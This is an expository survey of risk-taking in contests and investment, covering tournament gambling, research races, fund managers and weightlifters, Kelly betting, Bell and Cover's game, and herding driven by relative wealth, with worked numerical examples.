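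Contestants who are better than most but whose average score is below the cutoff also gain from gambling. If the top tenth win prizes, a contestant whose average is one unit above everyone else's wins 39% of the time when the standard deviation of that contestant's scores is 1, and 46% of the time when it is 3.

The half-of-contestants rule depends on gambles being roughly symmetrical. It can fail for long shots, like the one that usually lost to a safe option in Kolodny and Stern's simulations.

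### Choosing how hard to work as well

*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) studies tournaments in which players choose the variability of their results at no cost and then choose their effort. Even two equal contestants, who gain no advantage from more variable results, may choose them so that they can work less.

In an example with two players, the prizes differ by 3.5 coins and *x* units of effort cost *x*²/4 coins. If each player's output has a standard deviation of 1, each supplies 2 units of effort, the point at which the cost of a little more effort equals the gain. If both choose a standard deviation of 3 instead, each supplies only 0.67 units because effort has less effect on who wins. Each still wins half the time but saves about 0.9 coins of effort, while the employer loses two thirds of the expected output. If only one player moves from 1 to 3, both players' effort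 falls to about 0.9 units, so neither needs the other's agreement to reduce it.

*On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which players worked less when luck mattered more, as the theory predicts, but did not learn the strategy of choosing high risk beforehand. Overconfidence could be one reason. In the model in *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), players who overestimate what their ability contributes may take less risk than rational players. This makes sense if they believe they are ahead, since a leader wants to limit the role of luck.

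Gambling need not reduce effort if contestants choose their effort and their gamble at the same time, because then nobody can use a risky choice to make a rival try less hard. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let contestants add any fair gamble to their effort, provided that output never falls below zero. Suppose ten contestants compete for a single prize of 1, and *x* units of effort cost *x*². Without gambling, they must keep their effort unpredictable, since a rival could narrowly beat any fixed level. Their effort averages 0.18, and their combined costs use up the entire prize. With gambling, each supplies a steady 0.22, and the gamble makes output unpredictable. This effort costs each contestant 0.05, half of the expected prize of 0.1. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) also found that gambling can raise both effort and contestants' earnings.

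The results are uneven, though. A contestant in this example sometimes produces as much as ten times their effort, but half the time produces less than 2% of that effort. If the sponsor instead divides the prize equally among everyone except the last-place contestant, average effort stays at 0.22, and about three quarters of the outputs lie between 0.22 and 0.25. Contestants then accept a small chance of a very bad result in exchange for a slightly better typical one.

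Kim and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of costs, no division of the prize produces more average effort than winner-take-all. But a sponsor who dislikes variable results may still want to share the prize, as in this example, where sharing removes most of the variation without reducing effort.

### Tougher contests can pick worse winners

A firm that promotes its top performer is usually trying to find its ablest worker. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) shows that more competition can make the firm less likely to succeed. In the paper's example, half of all candidates are able and the rest are weak. An able candidate always beats a weak one if both play safe. Either can instead take a risk that leads to the best possible result or the worst. The chance of the best result is 1/4 for an able candidate and 1/5 for a weak one.

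With two candidates, both able and weak candidates play safe. A weak candidate who plays safe has a 25% chance of winning, because the rival is also weak half the time, while gambling offers only a 20% chance of the top result. The winner is able 75% of the time. With three candidates, a weak one who plays safe wins only if both rivals are also weak, so weak candidates start to gamble, and the winner is able only 66.5% of the time. (The paper gives 48.5%, because its formula counts only two of the three ways to draw each mixed group of able and weak candidates.) With a very large number of candidates, everyone gambles and the figure falls to 56%, only a little better than choosing by lottery.

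A better pool of candidates can have the same effect. If able candidates make up 60% of the pool instead of 50%, weak candidates in two-person contests begin to gamble, and the chance of an able winner falls from 75% to 74.4%. The fall is tiny, but a firm that paid to recruit better candidates would be no more likely to get an able winner.

These figures depend on how much weaker contestants can gain by taking risks. Hvide and Kristiansen point out that if results followed bell curves and contestants could increase their variance without limit, the contest would become a pure lottery. Limits on risk therefore help a contest identify ability. A less competitive prize structure can also help. Kim and colleagues cite work by Fang and Noe in which promotion rules of this kind reduced risk-taking and improved selection.

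Boldness can also make up for lower ability when contestants must spend money or effort to win. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, by March and Sahm, presents a model in which a less able contestant who is less afraid of risk can become the favorite if the prize is large enough, because the more cautious one holds back. In their laboratory experiment, boldness made up for some of the difference in ability, but the bolder, weaker contestant never became the favorite, even when the prize was five times as large.

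### Gambling at an average loss

Casino tournaments give each player the same number of chips and award the prize to whoever has the most at the end. Suppose two players each start with 100 chips and one never bets. The other bets one chip at a time on red at European roulette, and stops on reaching 101 chips or going broke. This player reaches 101 chips and wins the tournament about 95% of the time, but loses about four chips on average.

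*Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) works out what happens when everyone reasons this way. Each player watches a private balance that changes randomly, usually falling on average, and decides when to stop. A player whose balance reaches zero must stop. Stopping at the start isn't safe because a rival could then aim just above that level, so players keep taking bets even when they lose on average.

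Average losses are largest when the gamble is only slightly bad, because players abandon a very bad gamble almost at once but stay with a slightly bad one long enough for losses to accumulate. An investor whose fund managers compete for a bonus might therefore lose more when the available investments are slightly bad than when they are very bad.

Players who start behind take larger risks. In the two-player version, the player with fewer chips bets until they either reach the other's starting balance or go broke. If they reach it, they continue as an equal. If the bets are fair and the players start with 50 and 100 chips, the one behind goes broke half the time before drawing level and wins the tournament 25% of the time. Seel and Strack found that when the bets are unfavorable, unequal starts also increase the percentage of chips lost.

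The leader may have to gamble too. In Rtischev's model, from *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest*, players choose how much to stake on separate draws of the same lottery. Suppose one has 5 coins, the other has 3, and a bet doubles the stake with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it. The poorer player can stake 2.1 coins and overtake an idle leader 40% of the time. If the leader also stakes 0.1 coins, they tie when both bets win, and ties go to the player who started richer. The poorer player then comes out ahead only when their own bet wins and the leader's loses, which happens 24% of the time.

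In *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024), Embrey, Seel and Reiss tested Seel and Strack's predictions on 240 students in Maastricht. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with a higher chance of moving down. In the contest, the student in each pair who stopped at the higher number won a prize. In a second task, students had no rival, and their chance of winning the prize was the number they stopped at divided by 30. The best choice in this task was to stop immediately, at 15.

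| Chance of each upward step | Predicted average in the contest | Actual average in the contest | Actual average without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47% | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 33.8% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The contest results follow the predicted pattern, with the largest losses in the middle row. The students played for about 24 seconds on average with the mildest gamble, 9 seconds with the middle one and a quarter of a second with the worst. But the last column shows the same pattern for a task in which nobody had a rival to beat. With the worst gamble, the students even lost slightly less in the contest than alone. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the contest caused the gambling, and Embrey and colleagues suggest that some people simply enjoy taking risks.

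Other experiments fit tournament theory better. Embrey and colleagues describe one in which Nieken and Sliwka gave one of two players a head start, and the players who were behind tended to take more risk. In another, by Eriksen and Kvaløy, the best strategy was always to take no risk, yet players took more risk as the tournament became more competitive.

### Excessive risk in research races

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to choose a locomotive design. Kim and colleagues contrast the Cycloped, a fairly predictable horse-powered entry, with the Novelty, which could have delivered unprecedented power or failed spectacularly. The winner was the Rocket, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations. A sponsor in this position needs only one success and can tolerate many failures, so a winner-take-all prize seems ideal.

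The risk becomes excessive if every team takes it, because they may all fail. Suppose two teams can each solve a problem in 10 months by a known method. A new method takes 5 months with probability 0.6 and 60 months otherwise. The sponsor would like one team to use each method, because the first solution would then arrive after 7 months on average. If only the first team to finish wins, however, both choose the new method. It beats the known method 60% of the time, so each team improves its chance of winning by choosing it, whichever method its rival uses. Both attempts fail 16% of the time, and the average wait rises to 13.8 months, compared with 10 if both teams had used the known method.

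Suzuki (2010), in *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes*, analyzed races in which teams choose between a safe method and a new one, and each team privately knows how quickly it could finish by the safe method. In equilibrium, a team with the slowest possible safe time never uses the safe method, even if it would when working alone, because it would almost certainly lose. When the problem is hard enough that the new method is slow, too many teams choose it.

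One of Suzuki's remedies is a second prize. Teams in the model prefer to be paid early, so a second prize gives them something to lose by choosing a method that may take years. Another remedy is to decide at random whether to pay for coming first or for absolute performance. In the example of the two teams, suppose that paying for absolute performance means paying for any solution found within 10 months, and that the payment is as large as the prize for coming first. If the sponsor pays for absolute performance more than a fifth of the time, both teams prefer the known method and the wait falls to 10 months. This is shorter than 13.8 months but longer than 7, so too little competitive pressure can also lengthen the wait.

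Suzuki's main result seems to conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who find that winner-take-all often produces the highest expected best result. The results differ because Kim and colleagues consider fair gambles, which do not lower a contestant's average output. In the research race example, by contrast, the new method takes 27 months on average, nearly three times as long as the known one. Suzuki cites the Human Genome Project as a case where rivals did choose different methods. The US National Institutes of Health used an established technique and the company Celera Genomics used one whose effectiveness was unknown.

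### Fund managers, weightlifters and young tennis players

Investors tend to put new money into the funds that did best in the previous year, which turns each calendar year into a tournament. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested whether managers who were behind at mid-year responded by taking more risk. They used monthly returns for 334 growth-oriented American funds between 1976 and 1991, and compared how variable each fund's returns were before and after mid-year. Volatility tended to rise more in losing funds than in winning ones, and the difference grew over time as investors paid more attention to performance.

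Half a year has only about six monthly returns, a small sample for measuring volatility. In 2001 Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns for 230 funds, and the pattern disappeared. He attributed the earlier result to correlations between returns on successive days, which bias volatility estimates based on monthly data. The original finding is therefore weak evidence that managers gamble when they are behind.

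Managers may also face a second cutoff, below which they lose their jobs. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found in 2009 that managers who were behind at mid-year increased risk relative to the leaders when their jobs were fairly secure, but reduced it when dismissal was the greater concern. An average over good and bad years could hide both responses.

In weightlifting, researchers can observe the decision to take a risk separately from its outcome, because lifters announce the weight before each attempt. Lifters have three attempts at each of two lifts, and their heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts toward their total. Attempting a heavier weight could bring a higher place but is more likely to end in failure. In a 2012 study, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero used records of international competitions to examine how the weights lifters announced changed with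 their current rank.

Lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than the leaders did, as tournament theory predicts, but lower-ranked lifters took less risk than those just behind the leaders. A likely reason is that someone two kilograms short of a medal can attempt three more, while someone thirty kilograms short has no realistic attempt that would close the gap. The advice to maximize variability when weak therefore works only when more variability is available. Genakos and Pagliero also found that lifters performed worse when they were ranked near the top, despite having more to gain, so a leader's caution may not be enough to protect the lead.

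Prizes for rank can also affect who enters a contest. In tennis, about 1% of competitors earn almost half of the prize money. *Career Lotto* (Grove, Jetter and Papps, 2018) followed 13,447 ranked tennis players born between 1977 and 1986 from age 13 to 30. It used each teenager's ranking to estimate the range of prize money they could expect over a career, then examined who stayed in the sport. Teenagers were more likely to continue if their average prospects were good and less likely if their prospects were very variable, but prospects skewed by a small chance of enormous winnings made them more likely to continue. Without this skew, boys would have been an estimated 23% less likely to continue and girls 5% less likely.

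These estimates compare each player with the same player at other ages, so differences in family wealth or lasting talent are unlikely to explain them. The teenagers were attracted to a small chance of a large payoff, as buyers of lottery tickets are, although a tennis career takes years of training. Greater variability discouraged them, so the estimates do not show that they liked risk in general.

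## Betting to beat a rival and betting to grow fastest

A weightlifter or a candidate for promotion competes for a fixed prize, but an investor or a breeding population starts each round with what it had at the end of the last, so gains and losses multiply. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds may not be the one most likely to put a player ahead of a rival after the next round, or the one that maximizes the player's average share of total wealth.

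### The stake that grows fastest

A gambler can bet any part of their wealth, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If they stake a fraction *s*, heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + *s* and tails multiplies it by 1 − *s*. The average logarithm of the multiplier is

*G*(*s*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *s*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *s*)

The slope of this curve is 0.6/(1 + *s*) − 0.4/(1 − *s*), which is zero at *s* = 0.2. The gambler should therefore stake 20% of their wealth each time, which gives an average log growth of 0.020, or about 2% a toss. J. L. Kelly proposed this rule in 1956. For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

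The table shows what happens to one coin of starting wealth.

| Stake | Average log growth per toss | Wealth after 100 tosses with 60 heads | Average wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 51 |
| 30% | 0.015 | 4.4 | 339 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

The last column keeps rising because rare lucky runs account for most of the average. A gambler who stakes everything on every toss has about one chance in 15 billion trillion of surviving 100 tosses. Anyone who always stakes more than about 39% of their wealth will almost surely see it shrink toward zero, even though every bet is in their favor.

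Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, proved that the wealth of a rival using an essentially different strategy almost surely becomes a vanishing fraction of the Kelly bettor's. A strategy is essentially different if its shortfalls in average log growth add up without limit. A gambler who stakes too much for ten tosses and then returns to the Kelly stake of 20% may end up permanently behind or ahead, but the ratio of their wealth to the Kelly bettor's does not go to zero. Breiman also showed that Kelly betting is nearly the fastest way to reach a distant target. No other strategy can shorten the expected time by more than a fixed number of rounds, however distant the target.

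### Why the fastest grower can lose a short contest

Suppose a Kelly bettor and a rival start with equal wealth and bet on the same toss. The rival finishes ahead with probability 0.6 whether they stake everything or only 21%, because any stake above the Kelly bettor's 20% wins more on heads.

The rival who stakes everything has a 21.6% chance of not being broke after three tosses. The rival who stakes 21% is ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever heads make up more than about 60.25% of the tosses, which still happens 46% of the time after 100 tosses and 30% of the time after 10,000. A rival who stakes 30% is ahead 31% of the time after 100 tosses and 5% of the time after 1,000. Breiman's theorem is correct for all these rivals, but it does not give a number of tosses by which the Kelly bettor will be ahead.

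### Bell and Cover's game

Robert Bell and Thomas Cover asked how two investors should play if each wants to finish with more money than the other. They solved the game in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980, reprinted in 2011) and extended it in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988). Each player starts with one coin and may first swap it for a random amount that is never negative and averages at most one coin. Both then invest in the same market.

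The swap matters because a Kelly bettor who doesn't randomize is easy to beat by a small margin. A rival could swap the coin for a 100-in-101 chance of 1.01 coins, copy the Kelly bettor's stakes, and finish ahead 99% of the time. The Kelly bettor can prevent this by also swapping the coin for a random amount *U* that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

The proof compares the rival's final wealth, *W*, with the wealth *W*\* that one coin produces under Kelly betting. In the coin game, a rival who stakes *s* has a ratio *W*/*W*\* of (1 + *s*)/1.2 after heads and (1 − *s*)/0.8 after tails. The average ratio is

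0.6 × (1 + *s*)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − *s*)/0.8 = ½(1 + *s*) + ½(1 − *s*) = 1

In other markets, the average ratio is at most 1. If it were higher, a Kelly bettor could grow faster by moving a little wealth into the rival's strategy. For the same reason, no alternative can have an average relative fitness above 1 in a population that already grows as fast as possible. A fair swap by the rival doesn't affect the bound, because the swap is independent of the market and multiplies the average ratio by at most 1.

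The rival finishes at least level if *W* ≥ *U* × *W*\*, or equivalently if *U* is no larger than the ratio *W*/*W*\*. For a ratio *R* of up to 2, the chance of this is *R*/2. For larger ratios it is 1, which is less than *R*/2. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives

chance that *W* ≥ *U* × *W*\* ≤ ½ × average of *W*/*W*\* ≤ ½

The rival who stakes everything on one toss reaches this limit exactly. After heads, the ratio is 2/1.2, so the rival wins with probability 0.833. After tails, the rival has nothing, so the overall chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.833, or 0.5, compared with 0.6 against an unrandomized Kelly bettor. Over three tosses, the chance is only 0.216, because the rival's eightfold gain is much more than is needed to win.

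Bell and Cover show that the same strategy works over any number of rounds, even if the players can watch each other and make their swaps at the end. A player who departs from Kelly betting to set up a better final gamble loses at least as much as they gain from the better position. If the players reach the final swap with unequal wealth, the poorer one has to take more risk. With one coin against two, the poorer player should accept a 50% chance of going broke and otherwise draw an amount between 0 and 4 coins. This wins 25% of the time, as often as the player with half as many chips won in Seel and Strack's contest with fair bets.

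The swap leaves average wealth unchanged but reduces growth. It lowers the average logarithm of wealth by 0.31, about as much as 15 tosses of Kelly betting add. A player who made such a swap before every toss would soon be ruined. The swap is worthwhile only once, and only when finishing ahead is all that counts. If the players instead divided a prize in proportion to their final wealth, neither would gain from a swap, and both should use the Kelly stake.

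### Goals with a deadline

A player may also need to reach a target amount by a deadline. Suppose a player has 50 coins, needs at least 100 to win, and can bet on the 60% coin a limited number of times. Breiman found the best possible chance of success. With *n* tosses left, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of heads and tails. A player who has *k*/2ⁿ of the target can at best reach it on the *k* most likely sequences.

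When the player has half the target and three tosses left, *k* is 4. The four most likely sequences are three heads, with probability 0.216, and the three sequences with two heads, each with probability 0.144. The best chance of reaching the target is therefore 0.648. To get it, the player first stakes 25 coins. After heads, they have 75 and stake 25 again. If they win that bet, they stop, and if they lose it, they stake all 50 they have left. If the first toss is tails, they stake everything on each of the remaining two. The Kelly stake would bring them to at most 86.4 coins.

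| Tosses allowed | Best chance of doubling | Chance with the Kelly stake throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 76% |

The best stake depends on how many more coins a player needs and how much time is left. On the last toss, a player trying to reach 100 coins should stake 10 if they have 90 and everything if they have 50. A player with 40 can't reach 100.

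Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved the corresponding problem for an investor who can trade continuously in several stocks and a safe asset. The best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if an asset finishes above a set price and nothing otherwise. In the simplest case, with one stock, the policy does not depend on the stock's expected return, even though the Kelly stake is larger when the expected return is higher. This is because the price of such an option doesn't depend on the expected return, and the investor only has to find the one that pays the target amount and costs exactly what they have. Browne's method also works when the investor has to beat a changing benchmark, including the wealth of a Kelly bettor. The tendency of contestants who are behind to prefer more variance is a simpler version of the same result.

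In *Beating a moving target*, also from 1999, Browne considers a manager with no deadline who receives a bonus for beating an index by a set percentage but loses the job after falling behind it by another set percentage. The manager has the best chance of earning the bonus before losing the job by keeping a constant proportion of the fund in each asset, whether ahead or behind. If the goal is instead to beat the index as soon as possible on average, and the available investments are good enough compared with the index, Kelly's proportions are best.

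### The best stake for a larger share

Competition may also depend on shares of total wealth, as it depends on shares of the population in ordinary population genetics. *Evolution, finance, and the population genetics of relative wealth* (Orr, 2018) looked for the investment strategy with the highest expected increase in relative wealth. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) extended the analysis to longer horizons. In the model, one of two investors takes the other's strategy as given and chooses how much to put into a risky asset.

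Their conditions give these best stakes for a single toss of the 60% coin, if players can't bet on tails:

| Own share of wealth at the start | Rival stakes nothing | Rival stakes 20% | Rival stakes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 70% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| 90% | 11% | 20% | 29% |

The best reply to a Kelly bettor is always the Kelly stake. If the rival stakes too little, a poorer investor should stake more than Kelly and a richer one less. If the rival stakes too much, the advice is reversed. Let *K* be the Kelly stake, *g* the rival's stake and λ the investor's own initial share. When the bets are small, the best stake is approximately

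*K* + (*K* − *g*) × (1 − 2λ)/(2λ)

An investor with a tiny share of total wealth, like one of Orr's rare types, hardly affects the total. If the rival never bets, the total stays nearly constant, so the small investor does best by maximizing its average wealth, which means staking everything. If the rival stakes 40%, the total falls sharply after tails. Money the small investor has kept is then a larger share of the total, so not betting is best. A dominant investor already has most of the wealth and has more to lose than to gain from a large difference in results, so it moves its stake closer to the rival's.

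Lo and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, an investor should never stake more than a rival who stakes above the Kelly level, or less than a rival who stakes below it. Their comparison between richer and poorer investors also holds over many rounds, but only if the rival's stake is close to the Kelly level. Their proofs assume that each investor's stake stays fixed, and an investor who can adjust it as their share changes does better.

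A longer contest can call for a much smaller stake. Suppose the rival never bets and an investor who starts with 30% of the total wealth wants the largest expected share. The investor should stake 34% if the contest is a single toss, but only about 10% if it is very long. Any fixed stake below about 39% will eventually bring this investor nearly all the wealth, so the main remaining danger is an unlucky run, and a small stake protects against that. The stake that maximizes expected share therefore does not approach Kelly's as the contest gets longer, even though wealth still grows fastest with Kelly's stake.

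### Whether logarithmic preferences displace all others

Sinn (2003) claimed in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* that if a population contains a type that maximizes the average logarithm of its number of offspring, every type that keeps making different choices will shrink to a negligible fraction of the population, with a probability that approaches certainty.

The proof tracks the logarithm of the ratio between two types' numbers. Each generation adds a random amount to this logarithm, with a positive average in favor of the logarithmic type. After *T* generations, the expected lead is proportional to *T*, but its standard deviation grows only as fast as √*T*, so luck matters less and less. In the coin game, the expected log lead of the 20% stake over the 30% stake after 1,000 tosses corresponds to about 220 times as much wealth, with a 5% chance that the 30%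 stake is still ahead. (Sinn limits the variance of the difference in offspring numbers, but the proof needs that limit for the difference in their logarithms.)

The result depends on the assumptions that all members of a type share the same luck, that luck is independent from one generation to the next, and that no type ever draws zero offspring. Sinn also assumes that the number of offspring is proportional to wealth, in order to get from a logarithmic preference about offspring to one about wealth.

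Sinn accepts that individuals can be nearly risk-neutral about independent risks if their gene pool is large. If every member of a large population bet on its own coin toss with a 60% chance of winning, a type that staked everything would grow sixfold in ten generations, while the Kelly type would grow by only about half.

Even when risk is shared, a type with varied members may do better than one whose members all have logarithmic preferences. In Heller and Nehama's example, the only type that grew was one that split its members between the safe and risky options. Sinn's theorem compares the growth factors that types actually achieve, so it favors this divided type, even though its members don't all behave like logarithmic investors.

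Inheritance can also break the independence between generations. In the model in *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking*, families pass on wealth, and family lines that keep gambling can replace cautious ones even when the gambles are unfair. In markets, bettors' choices may also affect the odds. *Betting, Selection, and Luck* analyzes a repeated betting market in which one bettor may end up with all the wealth, or two different bettors may both survive indefinitely.

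Some evidence suggests that people's attitudes to risk fit the logarithmic rule when gains and losses multiply. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which participants' choices implied a roughly logarithmic utility curve when outcomes multiplied their wealth, and a nearly straight one when outcomes were added to it. This is hard to reconcile with a single inherited logarithmic curve for wealth, but it fits a more flexible tendency to favor growth.

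### When each criterion fits

Not every investor should maximize growth. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that the highest geometric-mean return is best only for investors with logarithmic utility. An investor who plans to spend the money after ten rounds may reasonably prefer a smaller or larger stake. But selection among lineages exposed to shared risk favors maximum growth, because the types that remain after many generations are the ones that grew fastest, whatever their members valued.

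The expected-share criterion suits an investor or manager whose reward is proportional to relative wealth on a known date. It predicts less reliably which type will eventually take over, because lucky runs inflate the average. If the reward goes only to whoever is ahead on that date, the size of the lead doesn't matter, and Bell and Cover's swap and the deadline policies apply.

One animal can face more than one of these problems. A male that competes once for a mate is in a contest for rank, where a long shot may be his best choice. But if a drought can destroy the food of his whole lineage, selection favors caution about that risk. He may therefore inherit both a tendency to gamble when competing for mates and a tendency to be cautious about drought.

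## When concern for relative wealth leads people to copy one another

An investor who fears falling behind a rival can make the same bets, because two equal fortunes stay equal if they rise and fall together. Investors therefore choose separately how much risk to take and whether to take the same risks as other people. Concern for relative wealth can lead them to copy one another or to avoid doing so. When many people copy, a whole town or industry can end up making the same bet.

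### The same bet or a different one

Two investors each put 1 coin into one of two independent assets. Each asset pays 2 coins or nothing, with equal odds.

| | Same asset | Different assets |
|---|---|---|
| Each investor's own chance of losing everything | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of finishing ahead of the other | 0% | 25% |
| Chance of finishing behind the other | 0% | 25% |
| Chance that both lose everything | 50% | 25% |

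If being ahead adds *g* to an investor's utility and being behind subtracts *l*, choosing different assets changes average utility by (*g* − *l*)/4. The investors therefore copy each other if falling behind matters more to them than getting ahead, and choose different assets if getting ahead matters more. Economists call the first attitude "keeping up with the Joneses" and the second "getting ahead of the Joneses."

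When two investors choose the same asset, each investor's risk is unchanged and neither risks ending up poorer than the other, but the chance that both are ruined doubles. If 100 investors chose 100 independent assets, about half would succeed. If they all chose the same asset, there would be a 50% chance that all 100 would lose everything.

Prizes based on wealth rank can encourage investors either to copy one another or to choose differently. Suppose nine of ten investors choose the same asset, and a lottery breaks ties. If only the richest investor wins a prize, the tenth has a 10% chance of winning by copying the others and a 30% chance by choosing the other asset. If everyone except the poorest wins a prize, the tenth has a 90% chance by copying and a 70% chance by choosing the other asset.

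By contrast, selection on shares of offspring does not generally favor copying. A type whose members all share the same luck usually grows more slowly than one whose members average as many offspring but take independent risks.

### Why neighbors' wealth can matter without envy

Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer showed in 2004 that people who care only about their own consumption may still want to keep up with their neighbors, because rich neighbors drive up the price of anything scarce. For example, in a town where each family has 100 coins and needs one nursery place, the number of places is fixed and the price is always half the average family's wealth. If the neighbors buy shares that will leave them with either 150 coins or 50, a place will cost either 75 or 25.

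| A family's choice | Left after paying if the shares do well | Left after paying if they do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Buys no shares | 25 | 75 |
| Buys half as many as its neighbors | 50 | 50 |
| Buys as many as its neighbors | 75 | 25 |

A family that keeps its savings in cash bears as much risk as one that copies its neighbors completely. Copying them halfway removes the risk, because the shares they hold pay off when nursery places are expensive.

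The family wouldn't need shares if it could fix the nursery price in advance. But in the 2004 model, many future suppliers of scarce local goods cannot borrow against their future income, so they trade too little in financial markets to offer such protection.

One family's shares also affect the others. Suppose half the families work for the company and have to keep shares that will gain or lose 50 coins. If the other families held no shares, average wealth would rise or fall by 25. But they protect themselves by buying shares that gain or lose about 17, so average wealth rises or falls by 33 and nursery prices vary more.

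In this example, the herd would disappear if everyone could sell, since each family copies only half of what its neighbors hold. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer found conditions under which copying sustains itself. Investors then hold risky portfolios even though the market lets them avoid all risk and another outcome would be better for everyone.

A family may even buy shares that lose money on average. Suppose the shares are so expensive that the family will either gain 20 coins or lose 30. Either way, it will have 45 coins left after paying for the nursery. Without the shares, it would have an equal chance of being left with 25 or 75, which under logarithmic utility is worth only about 43 coins for certain. The family may therefore want the shares even if it knows they are overpriced. Betting against them would leave it poorest when nursery places cost the most.

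In 2008 the same economists applied this reasoning to bubbles. In their model, investors compete for future investment opportunities and are afraid to trade against the crowd even though the bubble will probably burst. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer found that rational, risk-averse people may invest so much in a new technology that its expected return becomes negative.

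Rigoglioso (2007) gives the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s as an example. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than the country needed, and by 2003 fiber-optic networks had lost more than 90% of their peak value. But companies may also overbuild because each underestimates how much its competitors are building, so the boom fits the theory but is not strong evidence for it.

### Getting ahead by taking a private risk

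Copying its neighbors' investments protects the family because it must have a nursery place, whatever the price. If it could do without one, it might prefer to have spare money when its neighbors were poor and places were cheap. It would then want investments that did well when theirs did badly.

Roussanov (2010), in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, reached a similar conclusion from a direct concern for status, measured by share as a person's wealth divided by the average. Let *W* be the person's wealth, *A* the average wealth and η the weight on status. One version of the utility function is

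utility = −1/*W* + η*W*/*A*²

value of an extra coin = 1/*W*² + η/*A*²

Extra money is worth less to an investor when other people are rich. This gives the investor a reason to avoid the stock market, where gains come when everyone else is gaining too. A private business is more attractive because its success depends mostly on circumstances that other people don't share.

The effect is stronger for richer people. When η is 1, someone of average wealth has a relative risk aversion (a standard measure of caution about proportional gains and losses) of 1, and the equivalent measure of their extra aversion to economy-wide risk is also 1. Someone with twice the average wealth is more willing to take private risks, with a relative risk aversion of 0.4, but more averse to shared ones, with an extra aversion of 1.6.

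Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth and can invest only in the stock market and their own private business. The returns on the two investments are independent and have the same distribution. Investors who don't care about status split their money evenly to reduce risk. Roussanov shows that investors who care about status put more than half into their own businesses, and that this share approaches 100% as status becomes more important to them.

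This may explain why many wealthy American households keep much of their money in one business, although such investments seem to pay poorly for their risk. Roussanov chose the model's parameters to match how concentrated household portfolios are, so that match does not independently test the model. The model also implies that a third of households in the wealthiest 1% leave that group within ten years, which agrees with American data. But overconfident entrepreneurs might make the same investments, and Roussanov expects a full explanation to combine several causes.

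### Copying to protect a reputation

Managers may copy one another even if they don't care who is richer. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about how employers judge their ability may ignore their own information and copy another manager's investment.

Suppose half of all managers are skilled, but no manager knows whether they are. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. All skilled managers receive the same signal about it, which is right 80% of the time, while each unskilled manager's signal is no better than a separate coin toss. Two managers decide one after the other, and employers later learn whether the investment was good. If employers assume that both managers followed their own signals, they judge the second one as follows:

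| Result | Chance that the second manager is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both managers were right | 65% |
| Only the second was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only the second was wrong | 13% |

A manager's reputation suffers little when another manager makes the same mistake, because two skilled managers could have received the same misleading signal. If the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, that decision is equally likely to be right or wrong. The second manager's expected reputation is then 56% after copying and 33% after disagreeing. If employers realize that the second manager always copies, they learn nothing from agreement and the manager's reputation stays at 50%, but copying is still safer than disagreeing.

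Managers should stop copying one another for this reason if employers can measure their ability directly or cannot see their decisions. A family that needs a nursery place would still want to match its neighbors. The managers also discard useful information, while DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer's investors may all know that an asset is overpriced and buy it anyway.

### Why a race leader follows the boat behind

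A contestant who is ahead has a reason to copy even when the prize goes only to the winner. Suppose one yacht leads another by a minute and the trailing yacht turns right. The left side of the course will be either four minutes faster than the right or two minutes slower, with equal odds. If the leader goes left, it will finish five minutes ahead or one minute behind, so it wins half the time. If it also turns right, it is certain to win by one minute, although the left side is faster on average.

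The same reasoning applies to contests whose results follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between the two players' luck and *d* is the gap between their averages, then

chance that the player behind wins = Φ(−*d* ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2ρ*σ*₁*σ*₂))

With a gap of one unit, the chances are:

| Correlation between results | Both standard deviations are 1 | Both standard deviations are 3 |
|---|---|---|
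| 0 | 24% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The leader can tolerate a lot of risk if the follower shares all of it. The follower wants to take a different course, so the leader needs to see the follower's choice in time to respond.

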